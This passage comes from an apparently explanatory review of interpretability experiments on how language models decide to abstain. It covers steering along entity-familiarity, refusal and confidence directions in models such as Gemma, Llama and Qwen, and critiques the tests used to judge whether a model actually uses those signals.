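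In Llama, installation is (280 − 120) / (299 − 120), or 0.89, but removal is only 0.07. Gemma has the opposite pattern, with 0.27 for installation and 0.61 for removal. These differences are much larger than the statistical uncertainty. Rescue is weak in both models, at 0.26 in Llama and 0.09 in Gemma.

Both patterns make sense if the model combines several signals. If it declines when either of two signals marks an entity as unknown, installing one is enough to make it decline, but removing one has no effect because the other is still present. If it declines only when both signals mark the entity as unknown, removing one is enough to make it answer, but installing one isn't enough to make it decline. Llama's results resemble the first case and Gemma's the second, although in the first case Llama's rescue figure should be higher than 0.26.

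Che and Li caution that removal and rescue may understate how much the models use these directions, because earlier studies found that later components can compensate for edits to a layer or attention head. If later layers in Llama rebuild the familiarity signal from other information, removing it at one token will have little effect even if the model normally relies on it.

The effect of an edit can depend heavily on where it is made, as a test on another behavior, refusal, shows. Che and Li found a direction in Gemma that separates prompts that instruct the model to refuse from prompts that instruct it to answer. Setting the direction to its natural refusal value at the last prompt token in one layer raised refusals by 29 points, while removing it there lowered them by only 6. Removing it at every layer and position lowered them by 45. The location of the edit could also explain why Ferrando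 and colleagues greatly reduced abstention when they blocked the unknown-entity direction in every layer, although exchanging the latent's value at one token had little effect.

The tests can give high scores when a feature does carry a behavior. In a 70-million-parameter model, Che and Li tested a set of 147 SAE latents that track whether a subject is singular or plural, as in "The nurse is" and "The nurses are". Installation and removal were both about 0.95, and rescue was 0.88. This is an easier case than the entity signals, because the edit covered six layers rather than one. The scores also depended on how they wrote the values into the hidden states, not just on the feature. A method that matched the requested values more exactly gave only 0.80 for installation and 0.56 for rescue.

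### Perfect detection with weak or opposite steering

A direction in a model's hidden states can perfectly separate questions about real and invented entities, yet steering along it can make the model invent more answers. Galeone and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B 50 questions about invented entities, such as "What is the capital of Norlandia?", and 50 about real ones. From layer 5 onward, a linear probe at the last prompt token separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. But when they added the difference between the groups' average hidden states, the model declined less often and invented more answers.

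They also built two directions from the output matrix, which has a row for each token in the vocabulary. For the detection direction, they averaged the rows for cautious openings such as "Unfortunately" and subtracted the average row for confident openings such as "The" and "Paris". They built the refusal direction in a similar way, contrasting words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes".

Galeone and colleagues found that adding the direction built from cautious openings reduced invented answers from about 70% to about 40% on 100 questions about invented entities or facts, while the model still answered all 50 real questions. They write that the detection direction "barely steers behavior", which understates this result. The description is fairer for an SAE latent that was active on 88% of invented entities and no real ones, because amplifying it up to 50 times didn't make the model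 decline more often.

The paper's main measurement, the cosine similarity between the detection and refusal directions, was 0.12 in this model and between 0.12 and 0.20 across four models. The researchers interpret this as a small but consistent alignment, but much of it may come from the choice of words. "I" counts toward both directions and "The" counts against both, while "It" counts toward one and against the other. If the rows for all the words were equally long and at right angles to one another, this overlap alone would give a cosine of 0.11.

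The angle also doesn't predict behavior. Llama 3.2 1B had a cosine of 0.20 but declined every question about an invented entity, so information about which entities are real evidently reaches its output somehow. Galeone and colleagues accept that the angle can't predict how well steering will work.

As a partial remedy, they rotated the detection direction 15 degrees toward the refusal direction. On separate questions, steering with the result raised abstention from 40% to 73% for obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for subtler inventions, with one false refusal among 55 real questions. It isn't clear that the rotation itself helped, because in a preliminary test on 20 invented entities, the model declined 12 without steering, 17 with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

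### Refusal openings that turn into answers

Steering can also change how a reply begins without changing what the model goes on to do. Kazei took 30 ConfabQA questions on recent events that Qwen3-1.7B had answered with confabulations. He used the direction found by his probe to push the hidden state at the last prompt token toward abstention, then let the model continue without further changes.

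| Push, as a multiple of the hidden state's length | Reply opens like a refusal | Full reply is a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 13% |
| 0.9 | 97% | 30% |
| 1.8 | 100% | 30% |

A strong enough push made nearly every reply start with a phrase typical of the model's refusals, such as "As of", but in most cases the model went on to answer. Counting refusals by their opening words alone would therefore greatly exaggerate the effect.

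When Kazei made the model begin with one of these phrases without changing its hidden state, about a third of the replies again became refusals. This suggests that the push works almost entirely by changing the first word, though 30 questions are too few to rule out a small additional effect.

Pushing the model toward refusal also harmed correct answers. Of 30 questions it had answered correctly, it still answered 57% correctly after a push of 0.9, and it answered 30% wrongly. It rarely declined these questions. Many of the replies that were still correct opened like a refusal and then stated the right fact.

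Kazei got similar results with two other directions, one from an SAE latent and one that he optimized to produce refusal openings. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, so very different directions can have similar effects on behavior. Another probe separated refusals from confabulations equally well but had only about half the causal effect.

In Gemma 2 2B, up to 87% of the confabulations became full refusals, but reaching that rate took a push many times larger than the model's hidden states. Pushes of about 0.3 and 0.9 times the hidden states' length turned 30% and 40% of the confabulations into full refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for pushes in random directions. Kazei couldn't run a useful version of this test on Llama 3.2 3B because that model had produced too few confabulations.

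These experiments are evidence of control over how a reply opens, but they give little information about why the model opens with a refusal for one question and not another.

### Confidence and the choice to abstain

The strongest evidence that models act on an internal signal comes from experiments on confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave models 1,000 factual questions and first made them choose one of four answers to each. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen answer and rescaled it using separate questions so that it better matched the model's accuracy. They added a fifth option, abstaining, only in the second round, so the first-round confidence couldn't reflect it.

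Lower confidence in the first round predicted abstention in the second for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B. The researchers left a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions. For GPT-4o, a 10-percentage-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points.

Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions much better than question difficulty did. Kumaran and colleagues measured difficulty by how often GPT-4o answered correctly across 20 runs with the options in different orders. This control helps address the objection that confidence only reflects question difficulty. But confidence left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 0 means no better than always predicting the average rate).

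They then told the models to answer only if their confidence exceeded a stated threshold. The models abstained more at higher thresholds, and first-round confidence still predicted which questions they declined. GPT-4o abstained more often than the instruction required. When its confidence was 80%, it abstained about half the time even with a threshold of 46%. The original instruction had little effect on Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it abstain on every question at the 100% threshold.

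#### Steering confidence in Gemma

Kumaran and colleagues could steer only Gemma, because the experiment required access to hidden states. They built the direction from second-round questions that Gemma had answered correctly. For each question they computed

margin = probability of the best answer − probability of abstaining

The direction was the average hidden state at the last prompt token for 25 questions with high margins, minus the average for 25 with low margins.

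Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of the test questions. The strongest push toward low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push toward high confidence lowered it to 7.0%, averaged over layers 30 to 40. The pushes were at most 6% of the hidden state's length, far smaller than those used to steer with entity latents. Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell from 59.2% at the low-confidence end to 53.7% at the high-confidence end, as expected if it began to answer questions it was less sure of.

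The researchers used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the effect passed through confidence. Their intermediate measure, M, was the change in the margin caused by steering. The share of the effect that passes through M is

share = a · b / c

where a is the effect of steering on M, b is the effect of M on the log-odds of abstaining when steering is held fixed, and c is the total effect of steering. The product a · b was −0.55 and c was −0.82, so the share was 67%. A further 26% came from changes in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence.

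The 67% is less informative than it looks, because the margin almost defines the behavior it is supposed to explain. Gemma always chose its most probable option, so it abstained exactly when the margin fell below zero. An intervention that made Gemma more likely to abstain, without changing its relative confidence in the answers, would also change M. The steering direction has the same problem because it comes from the same margin. A better test would build the direction from the first round, where Gemma could not abstain. The analysis also assumes that steering doesn't change anything else that affects both M and abstention.

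#### Stated confidence as a second signal

Kumaran and colleagues found that stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even after they accounted for the probability of the answer. But stated confidence was worse than that probability at separating right from wrong answers.

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) later tested the two signals separately by steering Gemma 4. It first removed the part of the stated-confidence direction that overlapped with the direction for probability-based confidence. Steering along the remainder toward low confidence still raised abstention. Steering toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because the model already abstained rarely. The part of the probability direction that didn't overlap with stated confidence also changed abstention. At least under steering, then, each signal can affect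 whether the model abstains without the other.

In Gemma 3 27B, hidden states at the last prompt token explained 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence and 39% in stated confidence, but separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of only 0.59. Any information about correctness beyond the two confidence measures was no help in predicting abstention (AUROC 0.51). The model seems to abstain when its confidence is low, whether or not the low confidence is justified.

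### Different signals, positions and sizes of edit

Most of these results don't conflict, because the experiments changed different signals at different points in the model.

| Experiment | Signal | Position edited | Size of edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Che and Li, exchange | Familiarity of the entity | Last token of the name | Values from other questions |
| Che and Li, repeated steering | Familiarity of the entity | From the name to the end of the prompt | About twice the hidden state's length |
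| Kazei, Qwen3-1.7B | Coming refusal | Last prompt token | 0.3 to 1.8 times the hidden state's length |
| Kumaran and colleagues | Confidence relative to abstaining | Last prompt token | Up to 0.06 times the hidden state's length |

The position of an edit affects both the size of its effect and what the effect means. The model computes an entity's familiarity at the name, many steps before it replies. At the last prompt token, it is about to choose its first word, so an edit there can change the choice more directly. This makes influence easier to demonstrate but harder to interpret, because the edit may be changing the decision itself instead of the information behind it.

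Because the pushes in the confidence experiment were small, they are less likely to have disrupted the model in general. But the edited states may still have been outside the natural range. Much of a hidden state's length can be common to all prompts, so a push of 6% of that length may be large compared with the usual difference between two questions.

Che and Li made Gemma 2 2B abstain more often by adding the difference between its average hidden states for unknown and known entities. But when Galeone and colleagues added the difference between its averages for invented and real entities, the model abstained less often. The two teams used different entities, positions and sizes of edit, and we can't tell from their experiments which of these reversed the effect. A direction's label, such as "unfamiliar", is therefore a poor guide to what adding the direction will do.

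The removal score of 0.61 for Gemma's dense direction is more direct evidence of use, in Che and Li's sense, than the confidence steering, because every value they inserted occurred naturally. But it covers only one model and one token position. Researchers could test confidence the same way, by pairing questions that a model answers with high and low confidence when it cannot abstain, then swapping only the values along a confidence direction once it can. If the low-confidence value made the model abstain and the high-confidence value made it answer, this would be much better evidence that the model normally uses its confidence to decide whether to answer.
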